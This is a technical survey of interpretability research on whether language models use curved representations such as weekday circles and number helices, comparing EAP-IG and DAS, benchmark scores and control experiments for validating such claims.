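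The alignment map still needs limits even when activations stay close to natural ones. In the lookup-table example, (42, 17) could correspond to a point right next to the activation for an ordinary sentence whose answer is "John". The swapped activation would then look natural and give the predicted answer, even though that answer was already built into the map.

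## Tests of circles, helices and other shapes in published studies

Swapping points on a circle of months can show that a model uses the information the points carry, but not that it uses their circular arrangement. The model would give the same answers after each swap if we scrambled the twelve points and adjusted the next layer to match.

Three other interventions provide some evidence about shape:

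| Intervention | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an activation along the fitted curve | Whether the output passes through the values in between | The curve goes through the real data points, so the output should be right at those points anyway |
| Moving it the same distance off the curve | Whether the curve matters more than its surroundings | The new activation may be unnatural |
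| Replacing it with the matching point on the fitted shape | Whether the shape keeps what later layers need | A flexible enough shape can fit any data |

The third intervention needs a control with the same number of dimensions, because with enough dimensions a perfect fit is no evidence of a circle. For example, seven points never span more than six dimensions, so three circles on which the weekdays advance at different speeds can together fit the seven weekday points in any arrangement.

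Published studies have tested different combinations of the four claims: that the geometry is present in the activations, that it influences the output, that the model uses it on ordinary inputs, and that its shape matters.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known shapes in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar sparse autoencoder features and found that the groups for days and months formed circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about weekdays and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral correctly answered 31 about weekdays and 125 about months.

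To test the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a circle within the first five principal components, moved the activation to the point on that circle for a different day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. The position on the circle was therefore the only information about the day or month in the new activation.

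In early layers, patching the circle worked almost as well as patching in the whole activation from a prompt that named the other day. It usually worked better than patching only the first five principal components. But the second comparison favours the circle, because the five-component patch left any other traces of the original day in place.

The experiment supports the claims that the circle is present and that changing it can change the output. It also shows that the position on the circle is enough for the later layers when nothing else identifies the day, which is partial evidence that the models rely on it. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so for that model there is evidence only that the circles are present.

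Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which they took as evidence that the model encodes the day as an angle. A simpler mechanism that involves no rotation would give the same result. If a later layer has one direction for each day and selects the day whose direction best matches the activation, the choice depends only on the angle.

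### Adding months without rotating the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to test whether Llama-3.1 8B adds months by rotating the circle. It looked for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer in the activations at the final token.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, IIA was above 95% for both the starting month and the number to add. After that MLP, IIA fell by about 80 percentage points for the starting month and reached 100% for the answer. The fall suggests that the subspace for the answer held a computed answer, not just the two inputs.

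If the model adds by rotating the circle, the circle should appear where the addition happens. Probes detected it at the starting month's token throughout the model. At the final token, they did not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. The search covered only the first five principal components, so it could have missed a circle in components that explain less variance.

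Instead, Llama seems to number the months and use ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Several results support this:

- **From addition to months:** The researchers patched the answer subspace from sums such as "6+8=" into questions about months. The model gave the month that matched the sum about as often as it normally gets such questions right.
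- **From months to addition:** The reverse patch produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers. A subspace that held only a position on the circle of months could not do this.
- **Mistakes:** With up to 24 months to add, Llama was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it had to wrap around to January. A rotation should make wrapping no harder, although the larger numbers in these questions may explain part of the difference.

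Probes trained on ordinary addition found circles for the sums, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, 4 and 14 share a point on the period-10 circle but lie on opposite sides of the period-20 circle. Moving activations to the position of a different sum on these circles changed the model's answers about months as predicted. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so the activations were far from those the model normally produces.

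The best evidence that the model relies on these circles comes from 28 neurons in layer 18 whose outputs overlap strongly with the DAS subspace for sums. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that each write to a circle with a particular period. For example, the outputs of the period-5 group add up to a vector that points to the correct place on the period-5 circle.

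There is therefore good evidence that Llama-3.1 8B relies on its base-10 circles, and some evidence that their shape matters. The evidence suggests that the circle of months stores the starting month but that the model does not use it to add. An experimenter who had only swapped positions on that circle could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about how the model adds.

### The number helix

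Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found similar circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B. They proposed that the activation for a number a is approximately a matrix C times this list:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one value of T, the point representing a number would move around a circle and along a line as the number increased, tracing a helix. With four values, the list has nine entries, and the paper calls the shape a generalised helix.

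They tested the helix by replacing real activations with fitted ones. For example, with 45 + 30 as the clean prompt and 12 + 30 as the corrupted one, they ran the model on the corrupted prompt, replaced the activation for 12 with the helix fit's activation for 45, and measured how much the logit for 75 rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation for 45, its first nine principal components, a fit using the circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial fit.

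For each description, the table shows the largest average rise in any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from patching in the real activation.

| Task | Principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
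| Remainder when dividing a by 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

On addition, the helix recovered more of the effect than any other description, even though the principal components had an advantage. They came from the real activation for 45, while the helix's value came from a formula. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no meaningful effect, so having nine terms is not enough to explain the result.

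With these controls, the test gives better evidence about shape than a swap does. The formula predicts where each number must be for the later layers to use it, and predicts this better than other descriptions of the same size. But the test would also succeed on a model that stored a separate response for each number, as long as the formula put every number in the right place. The circles do nearly as well without the line, so the evidence for periodic structure is much stronger than for a helix in particular. The principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that the activations contain other structure that the model uses for those tasks.

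Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix's dimensions hurt the model's performance on addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This supports the claim that the model relies on the helix's subspace, though removing so much can also produce unnatural activations.

They then looked for the components that do the addition in GPT-J. A few attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use these helices to build a helix for the sum, and most of the later MLPs turn that helix into an answer. They used attribution patching to find the most important neurons. The model still answered 80% of prompts correctly when they kept only the top 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their averages. It kept about 75% of that performance when they replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted combinations of lines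 and waves.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### Moving along the curve and off it

Wurgaft and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1 8B's layer 28 activations over questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. To steer the model's answer from Tuesday to Friday, they moved the activation either along this curve or in a straight line, stopping at 50 points. The most likely answer changed from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday along the curve, but jumped between non-consecutive days on the straight line.

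They also drew a curve through the model's normal output probabilities for each answer, then measured how far the outputs strayed from it during steering. Smaller distances mean more natural outputs.

In a second experiment, they chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The last two columns of the table show how closely those activations and a straight line each matched the original activation curve. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

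| Concept | Distance from natural outputs: curve | Distance from natural outputs: straight line | Match to the activation curve: reverse search | Match to the activation curve: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

They found similar results for tokens arranged on a grid that the model had to learn from the prompt. Steering along one axis of the grid changed the predicted token's row or column and left the other nearly unchanged.

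These results show that moving along the curve changes the output in an orderly way. They are weaker evidence that the curve itself matters, because it passes through the average activation for every intermediate day and the straight line does not. A stricter control would connect the same averages with short straight segments. If that path worked just as well, the order of the days would matter but the curvature between them would not. The reverse search has a similar limitation because its target outputs also pass through each day in turn. It also searched only within 32 of the 64 dimensions in which the researchers had fitted the curve.

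Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days mean anything. When they steered in layer 28 of Llama-3.1 8B, they reproduced the smooth changes in the output. But when they steered in layer 2, the output moved in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly between days. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a small change in the activation there changes the probabilities fairly directly. When the steering happens earlier, the remaining layers can pull an in-between activation towards one of the days.

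They measured how sensitive later activations were to small changes around the circle, and found the lowest sensitivity at the seven days. This pattern extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that models are less sensitive near natural activations, which suggests that the points between the days are unnatural. This evidence is indirect, and the effect was weaker, though still present, after they removed the logits for the names of the days.

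They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day:** Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size. Moving halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the same distance off the circle, in a direction associated with the time, changed it by one to two hours.
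- **Uncertainty:** When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the circle, but usually stayed on one day's spoke.
- **Ordinary text:** In web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of this came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed the shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

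The movements along and off the circle had the same length, which makes them useful to compare. Moving the activation that far in a random direction also had almost no effect, so movement alone does not explain the change in the hour.

These studies suggest that the weekdays lie in order around a circle but that the points between them have no clear meaning. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the order of the seven points, so the arrangement may still matter. Weekdays are also separate categories, whereas a continuous concept such as colour might have meaningful points all along its curve.

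### When an angle is not a position on a circle

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, also used the months task, with Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They replaced either the direction or the length of an activation vector and kept the other fixed. Replacing the direction at the final token shifted the answer in roughly the last third of the layers, while replacing the length had no effect in any layer.

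This shows that the direction of the final token's activation can control the answer, but it does not test the circle of months. The intervention changed the direction of the whole vector, which has thousands of dimensions, and could give the same result with the months in any order. Part of the result also follows from how these models produce logits. Near the end of the model, lengthening the vector scales up all the logits together, which makes the model more confident without changing which month has the highest logit.

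Changing the direction at the token for the starting month failed in every layer, which is harder to explain. Engels and colleagues changed the answer by moving the activation at that token to a new point on the circle, and adding the average difference between two months also worked there in Haim and McNamee's own experiments. So the failure doesn't show that the month's position in early layers has no effect.

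### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for how a language model might use a curved shape. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to compute how many characters are already on the line.

One study found that a language model represents the number of characters in the current line along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Attention heads then twist this curve to estimate how far the text is from the edge. In a simplified version, the current count and the line width are vectors on similar curves. Rotating one curve by a fixed amount makes the two vectors line up best when a certain number of characters remain.

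Finally, the model places its estimates along perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. For example, if one axis is the remaining space and the other is the length of the next word, a straight line separates words that fit from words that don't.

In this account, the shape is part of the computation. If we scrambled the order of the counts along the curve, a probe could still recover each count, but a single twist could no longer compare them with the line width. Evidence for the twisting step would therefore support all four claims, including the claim that the shape matters.

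Gurnee and colleagues checked their account with causal interventions. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the model's count. The illusions change the text rather than editing the activations directly, so they avoid the problem of artificial activations. They are good evidence about which inputs affect the counting mechanism, but they don't show that the model stores the count on a curve, because a sequence could disrupt the count however it is stored.

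### A clear curve that had no effect

A curve can look convincing and still fail a basic causal test, as in *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, an unfinished blog post by jackransome. The post studies how Qwen3-14B keeps track of up to six people in a prompt. Each person fills a container with a different drink, followed by a question about one of them. Earlier work found that a Llama model labels people by the order in which they appear and uses the label as a pointer to the right drink.

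Linear probes identified a person's place in the order from the activation at their name with 98% accuracy. The places lay in order along a clear curve when plotted on the three main directions in the probes' weights. But swapping the coordinates along these directions between two names did not change the model's answer in any layer tested.

jackransome then trained a variant of DAS to find three directions that would change the answer to the other person's drink. It succeeded on 86% of 64 new prompts. The test was less one-sided at the colon just before the answer, where the model uses the pointer:

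| Where the swap took place | Accuracy of the probes | Answers changed by swapping the probes' subspace | Answers changed by swapping the learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's names | 98% | 0% | 86% |
| Final colon | 98% | 60% | 88% |

The neatness of a plot was a poor guide to whether the subspace had an effect. The probes' subspace formed a clear curve at the names, where it had no effect, and a much less coherent one at the colon, where it often had one. The learned subspace at the colon also looked confusing until the activations were separated by the number of people in the prompt, which showed that each group formed its own curve. A linear probe may have missed these directions because the same place in the order has a different position in each group.

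The evidence therefore shows only that the probes' curve is present at the names. The failed swap does not rule out that the model uses this curve, because it covered only the three main directions. The learned subspaces can change the output, but no experiment tested whether their curves matter.

Some of the changed answers in the successful swaps could also come from an exaggerated signal. Unlike standard DAS, the equations in the post don't require the learned directions to be perpendicular and of length 1, and directions longer than 1 would make the swap move the activation too far. Repeating the test with a proper projection would help rule this out.

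None of these studies applies both EAP-IG and DAS to the same shape. The two that come closest are *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which uses DAS, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, which uses attribution. *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses the learned subspace to find the neurons that write to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark scored neurons with ordinary attribution patching but did not score the connections between them.

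### A protocol for sorting the evidence

Researchers often use different standards to decide when a pattern counts as used. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, proposed fixed rules that give one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The tests find no reliable sign of the representation or its use |
| Present only | The information is recoverable, but there is too little evidence that the model uses it |
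| Causal use | The information is recoverable, and changing it affects the output more than matched controls do |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, conflicting or too close to call |

A verdict of causal use also requires that more than 60% of the altered activations look natural and that more than half of the effects appear on the examples the explanation predicts. The researcher sets the thresholds using models whose status is known, before looking at the results for the model under study.

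Cao and Wang tried the protocol on T5 models that they had trained to turn sentences into simple logical statements, such as who helped whom. They tested two explanations of how the models handle new combinations of words. The first, that the models store which word fills each role, received a verdict of causal use. The second, that the models use more distributed geometric structure, was judged unsupported because none of the 36 candidate structures passed.

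Cao and Wang built nine further models with known status to check the rules for geometry. The protocol correctly classified all six that should have been "unsupported" or "causal use", but only one of the three that should have been "present only". Three models are far too few to estimate the success rate for that category, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Incorrect labels may also explain some of the errors. Cao and Wang made these models by weakening the decoder's access to the information, for example by reducing its attention to a quarter of the normal strength, so some may still have used the information a little.

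The full protocol gave better results in a larger test of 41 cases. The model used the information in seven of these cases and did not use it in the other 34. Treating recoverable information as used gave 13 false positives among the 34, relying on interventions without the extra checks gave seven, and the full protocol gave one. The full protocol also identified all seven cases in which the model used the information. It reached no conclusion in six of the 41 cases.

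The negative result on geometry does not apply to circles or helices, because Cao and Wang left curved shapes out of their search. To test a circle of months, a researcher would have to supply ways to detect, swap, remove and restore it, along with controls for each. Even then, a finding of causal use could be due entirely to the information about the month. To show that the circular arrangement matters, the researcher would also need a control that arranges the months differently in the same number of dimensions.

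## How the two checks compare as validation steps

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and distributed alignment search (DAS) test different claims and fail in different ways, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes.

| | EAP-IG | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which connections affect the behaviour when the input changes from clean to corrupted? | Does swapping a subspace change the output as a stated algorithm predicts? |
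| What the researcher supplies | Pairs of inputs and a performance measure | Pairs of inputs, an algorithm with named variables, a site in the network and, in standard DAS, a subspace size |
| Unit of analysis | An edge between two components | A subspace of the activations at one site |
| Cost | About six runs of the model per pair, for all edges at once | A separate training run for each variable, site and size |
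| Typical false positive | A component that matters for some reason other than the shape | A direction that works when swapped but that the model doesn't normally use |
| Typical false negative | An edge with a flat gradient, effects that cancel, or a small share of a widely spread signal | A variable at another site or in a non-linear form |
| What a null result means | The edge had little estimated effect for these pairs | Training found no linear subspace at this site that fits this algorithm |

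DAS requires much more computation when the researcher doesn't know where to look. Li and colleagues trained a one-dimensional subspace for five passes through the data at each candidate layer and token. With 12 layers, 15 tokens and four subspace sizes, a full search would take 720 training runs for one variable. Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace size during training, would reduce this to 180.

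### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same tasks and data. Its circuit localization track scores methods such as EAP-IG that find important components and connections. Its causal variable localization track scores methods such as DAS that find a named variable inside an activation.

Both tracks use four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions (ARC). The variable track adds RAVEL, which tests whether a subspace separates one attribute from others.

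The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. GPT-2 small is used only for IOI because it got at most 9% of questions right on the other tasks.

### How EAP-IG scored

A circuit's faithfulness depends on how many edges it keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. They then compute two areas, where k is the share of edges kept and f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit of that size:

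circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well. Like faithfulness, it can exceed 1. A low CMD means that the circuits behave like the full model, including its weaknesses.

Small circuits have very little effect on either area. Suppose a method's circuits keep none of the behaviour with up to 2% of the edges and all of it with 5% or more. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives a CMD of only 0.035, even though every circuit small enough to study by hand fails. If the circuits keep nothing until they include the whole model, the CMD is 0.75. Randomly chosen circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75.

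*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the benchmark's private test data. The table shows their averages over eleven combinations of model and task. The last column is for the model with the known circuit and gives the chance that an edge in that circuit scores higher than an edge outside it.

| Method | Average CMD (lower is better) | Average CPR (higher is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
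|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had a higher CPR than EAP on all eleven combinations. But the two methods had almost the same CMD, which is more relevant to explaining what the model does. Blending inputs also gave no improvement over EAP on the known circuit. That circuit comes from a single artificial model, but it is the only model where researchers can check the edges against the truth. In that test, another edge outranked an edge from the real circuit more than a quarter of the time.

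Three teams submitted new circuit methods in 2025. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to remove. On the IOI task with GPT-2 small, the averaged scores gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. On the multiple-choice task with Qwen, averaging raised the CPR only from 1.16 to 1.19.

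Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept edges whose scores had the same sign across resampled data, and also changed how they selected edges. Their method's CMD was close to EAP-IG's on eight of nine combinations of model and task, but for Llama on the multiple-choice task it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 small and 0.57 for IOI on Qwen. A good score on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

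### How DAS scored

The variable track scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The table shows the IIA, in percent, at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. It compares DAS with methods that learn which neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features to swap, and with swapping the whole activation.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
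|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Carried digit in addition | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |
| Order of the answer choices | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

DAS was best or tied for best on every variable, although on Gemma-2 2B it scored lower than neurons on the carried digit (35% compared with 43%). Autoencoder features did no better than neurons overall. This matters for geometry because researchers sometimes find circles by grouping these features.

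In the last row, swapping the whole activation at the best layer already gives the predicted answer every time, so a perfect DAS score doesn't show that DAS has isolated anything.

Lea Hirlimann and colleagues later improved on DAS by adding non-linear steps to its training. Their simpler version raised IIA on Llama from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language, but made no difference for the carried digit. Because of the limits on alignment maps discussed earlier, Arad and colleagues call for more controls to ensure that such methods find variables in the model rather than learning them on their own.

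### Why the two tracks need separate rankings

A CMD of 0.07 for EAP-IG and an IIA of 83% for DAS can't be converted to a common scale. In the circuit track, researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit, and a good result is that the output hardly changes. In the variable track, they swap part of an activation and want the output to change as predicted. The circuit scores use a continuous logit difference, while IIA is the share of answers that match the prediction. DAS also trains on the predicted answers, whereas EAP-IG uses no hypothesis about variables.

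The two tracks also have different trivial solutions. In the circuit track, keeping the whole model gives perfect faithfulness without locating anything, so the track includes tests at many smaller circuit sizes. In the variable track, swapping a whole activation can give perfect IIA without isolating a variable, so the track must also include other variables for which swapping the whole activation fails.

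### One network can have many explanations

Even when both methods succeed, a different explanation might also pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for explaining a network. In "where-then-what", researchers locate a circuit and then work out what it computes, which is how they use EAP-IG. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as with DAS.

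In one study, researchers trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, 85 circuits reproduced the answers perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Starting from algorithms did not give a single explanation either, since several algorithms fit the network and the search found 159 minimal alignments that matched it perfectly. Some of these explanations may differ only in minor details, so the totals probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms.

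*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an even smaller network to explain how this happens. The network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "true" if either node is true. The table compares three proposed circuits. In the last two columns, X is false and the researcher sets one node to true, which makes the real network output "true".

| Proposed circuit | Matches the normal answers | Prediction when A is set to true | Prediction when B is set to true |
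|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | True | False (wrong) |
| B only | Yes | False (wrong) | True |
| A and B | Yes | True | True |

A faithfulness test can't distinguish between the circuits, and preferring the smallest still leaves two. Setting one node at a time to the value it would have if X were true identifies the circuit with both nodes. This is an interchange intervention, so in this respect the kind of test DAS uses provides more information than a faithfulness test. But a high IIA for one algorithm doesn't rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one.

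EAP-IG can detect redundant nodes that exact patching misses when it patches them one at a time. Suppose the output is min(A + B, 1), where nodes A and B both equal X, and X is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still supplies the answer, so exact patching gives each node a score of 0. EAP-IG moves both nodes together. With many steps, the average slope for each is 0.5, so each gets a score of −0.5, which indicates that both may matter.

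### Do the alternatives matter?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Those who think understanding requires a unique explanation could adopt stricter criteria or demand several kinds of evidence.

Explanations with different parts may also describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this for their copying circuits, and a smaller test on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern in all five models. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher therefore has to test each case by running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others.

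In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose the general criterion that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) covers the narrower case where an algorithm already matches the network, and identifies which changes to the representation are guaranteed to preserve that match.

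The problem may be worse in larger networks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that, among small networks, those with larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) also provides evidence from pretrained language models. It uses two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba before answering "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a question about the main character usually made the model answer the two-step question with the intermediate step, "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

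As few as four neurons were enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's preference on the *Lion King* question. Among the questions where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. So a working subset may not be the only one, even within a small group the researcher has already selected.

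*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that even a method guaranteed to recover one particular feature may not show that the model computes with it.

### Testing against random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability researchers need a similar check, running their whole method on a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for.

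The simplest such network has the same architecture but random weights. The researcher repeats the analysis on several random copies and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

If none of 20 copies scores as well as the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Comparing trained models with randomized ones changes what several probing results mean. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but none did reliably better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did reliably better than those on the randomized copies. For the coordinates of places in Pythia-160M, the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the last layer's output still explained 38% when the layers had random weights.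 The trained model's final layers explained significantly more, which suggests they add some spatial structure.

The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so failing the test does not show that the information is absent. Word embeddings already carry a lot of grammatical information, and random layers preserve much of it.

For DAS, the researcher must train a new subspace on each random copy of the model, because there is no reason to expect a subspace learned on the trained model to work there. Randomising the whole model is less useful for EAP-IG, because a random model can't do the task. It performs about the same on clean and corrupted inputs, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero. Randomising only the component that contains the shape avoids this.

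Passing a test against random weights still leaves other explanations open, because a trained model can contain dormant directions that its random copies lack. Comparing chosen neurons with random ones can also be too easy a test to pass, as another experiment by Yavuz shows. Setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons also affected new questions in the same way.

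But replacing these neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needs the neurons for the task, but there is no evidence that they encode the name of a capital. The equivalent control for a circle of months is to replace June's activations with those for another month, because setting them to zero could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

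### Reading agreement and disagreement

The two methods can give four combinations of results for a component:

| | DAS finds a working subspace | DAS finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **EAP-IG selects the component** | The model may use the subspace, but the component could matter for another reason | The component probably matters, but the hypothesis or the site may be wrong |
| **EAP-IG does not select it** | The subspace may be dormant, or the signal may be spread over many components | There is no evidence of use, but both methods may have missed it |

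Even when both checks succeed, their results may concern different signals. For example, an attention head may carry both the month and the type of question. Splitting the edge scores between the subspace and its complement, then patching each part, can test for this.

The two methods can also produce false positives for the same reason, because researchers often use the same input pairs for both. For example, the pairs might change the type of question along with the month, and this flaw could mislead both methods. If each method had a 20% chance of a false positive, both would be wrong 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but a shared flaw could raise that to nearly 20%.

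**Only DAS succeeds.** In this case, the model may not use the direction DAS found. In the layer 8 MLP in the IOI task, the DAS direction seemed to carry the position signal, but patching the whole layer and the control with random weights both gave evidence against this. The patching result was measured directly, not with EAP-IG, but EAP-IG tries to estimate the same kind of effect.

A signal spread over many heads can produce the same pattern of results for a different reason. Suppose four heads each add 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", and patching a head changes its contribution to −1. Patching one head lowers the total from 4 to 2, so the answer is still "Mary". Patching all four lowers it to −4, and the answer becomes "John". A test that patches one head at a time and counts changed answers would give every head a score of zero, while DAS could find the signal in the heads'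 sum.

Something similar happened in GPT-2 small when Wu and colleagues trained DAS on individual heads in layer 8. Mueller and colleagues therefore look for the IOI variables in the outputs of four heads together.

EAP-IG uses the logit difference, so it could find the four heads in the example. But if 40 heads shared the signal equally, each would have a fortieth of the total effect, and all might fall below the circuit's cut-off.

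Patching the whole site helps tell these cases apart. For IOI, it had the expected effect in the residual stream but not in the layer 8 MLP. If patching single heads has little effect, the researcher can patch them as a group.

When EAP-IG succeeds but DAS fails, the component can be essential without holding the proposed variable. For example, the first layer of Geiger and colleagues' networks for comparing pairs of objects represented whether each pair matched, but DAS could not find the first object's identity there. In such cases, testing a different hypothesis about the model's algorithm is often more useful than trying a larger subspace.

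**Neither check succeeds.** This is the weakest of the four results. Directly patching the shape's coordinates everywhere they appear is still the better test of whether the model ignores them.

### Which control addresses which failure

*Position* (2026) lists assumptions that often go unstated in interpretability papers. Researchers who use patching assume, for example, that the chosen components account for every causal path, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and that the performance measure reflects the property of interest. They can test many of these assumptions.

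| Possible failure | Control |
|---|---|
| The gradient estimate is wrong | Patch the edge directly |
| The edge enters the circuit by chance | Repeat the search on resampled data |
| The component supports the task but doesn't hold the variable | Replace its activation with one from a similar input that differs only in the variable |
| Several components can replace one another | Patch them together |
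| The DAS direction is dormant | Patch the whole component, and repeat DAS with random weights in that component |
| DAS has too many directions to choose from | Train it on random copies of the model, and test it on new words |
| The subspace holds the inputs to a variable instead of its value | Use DAS to look for those inputs inside the subspace |
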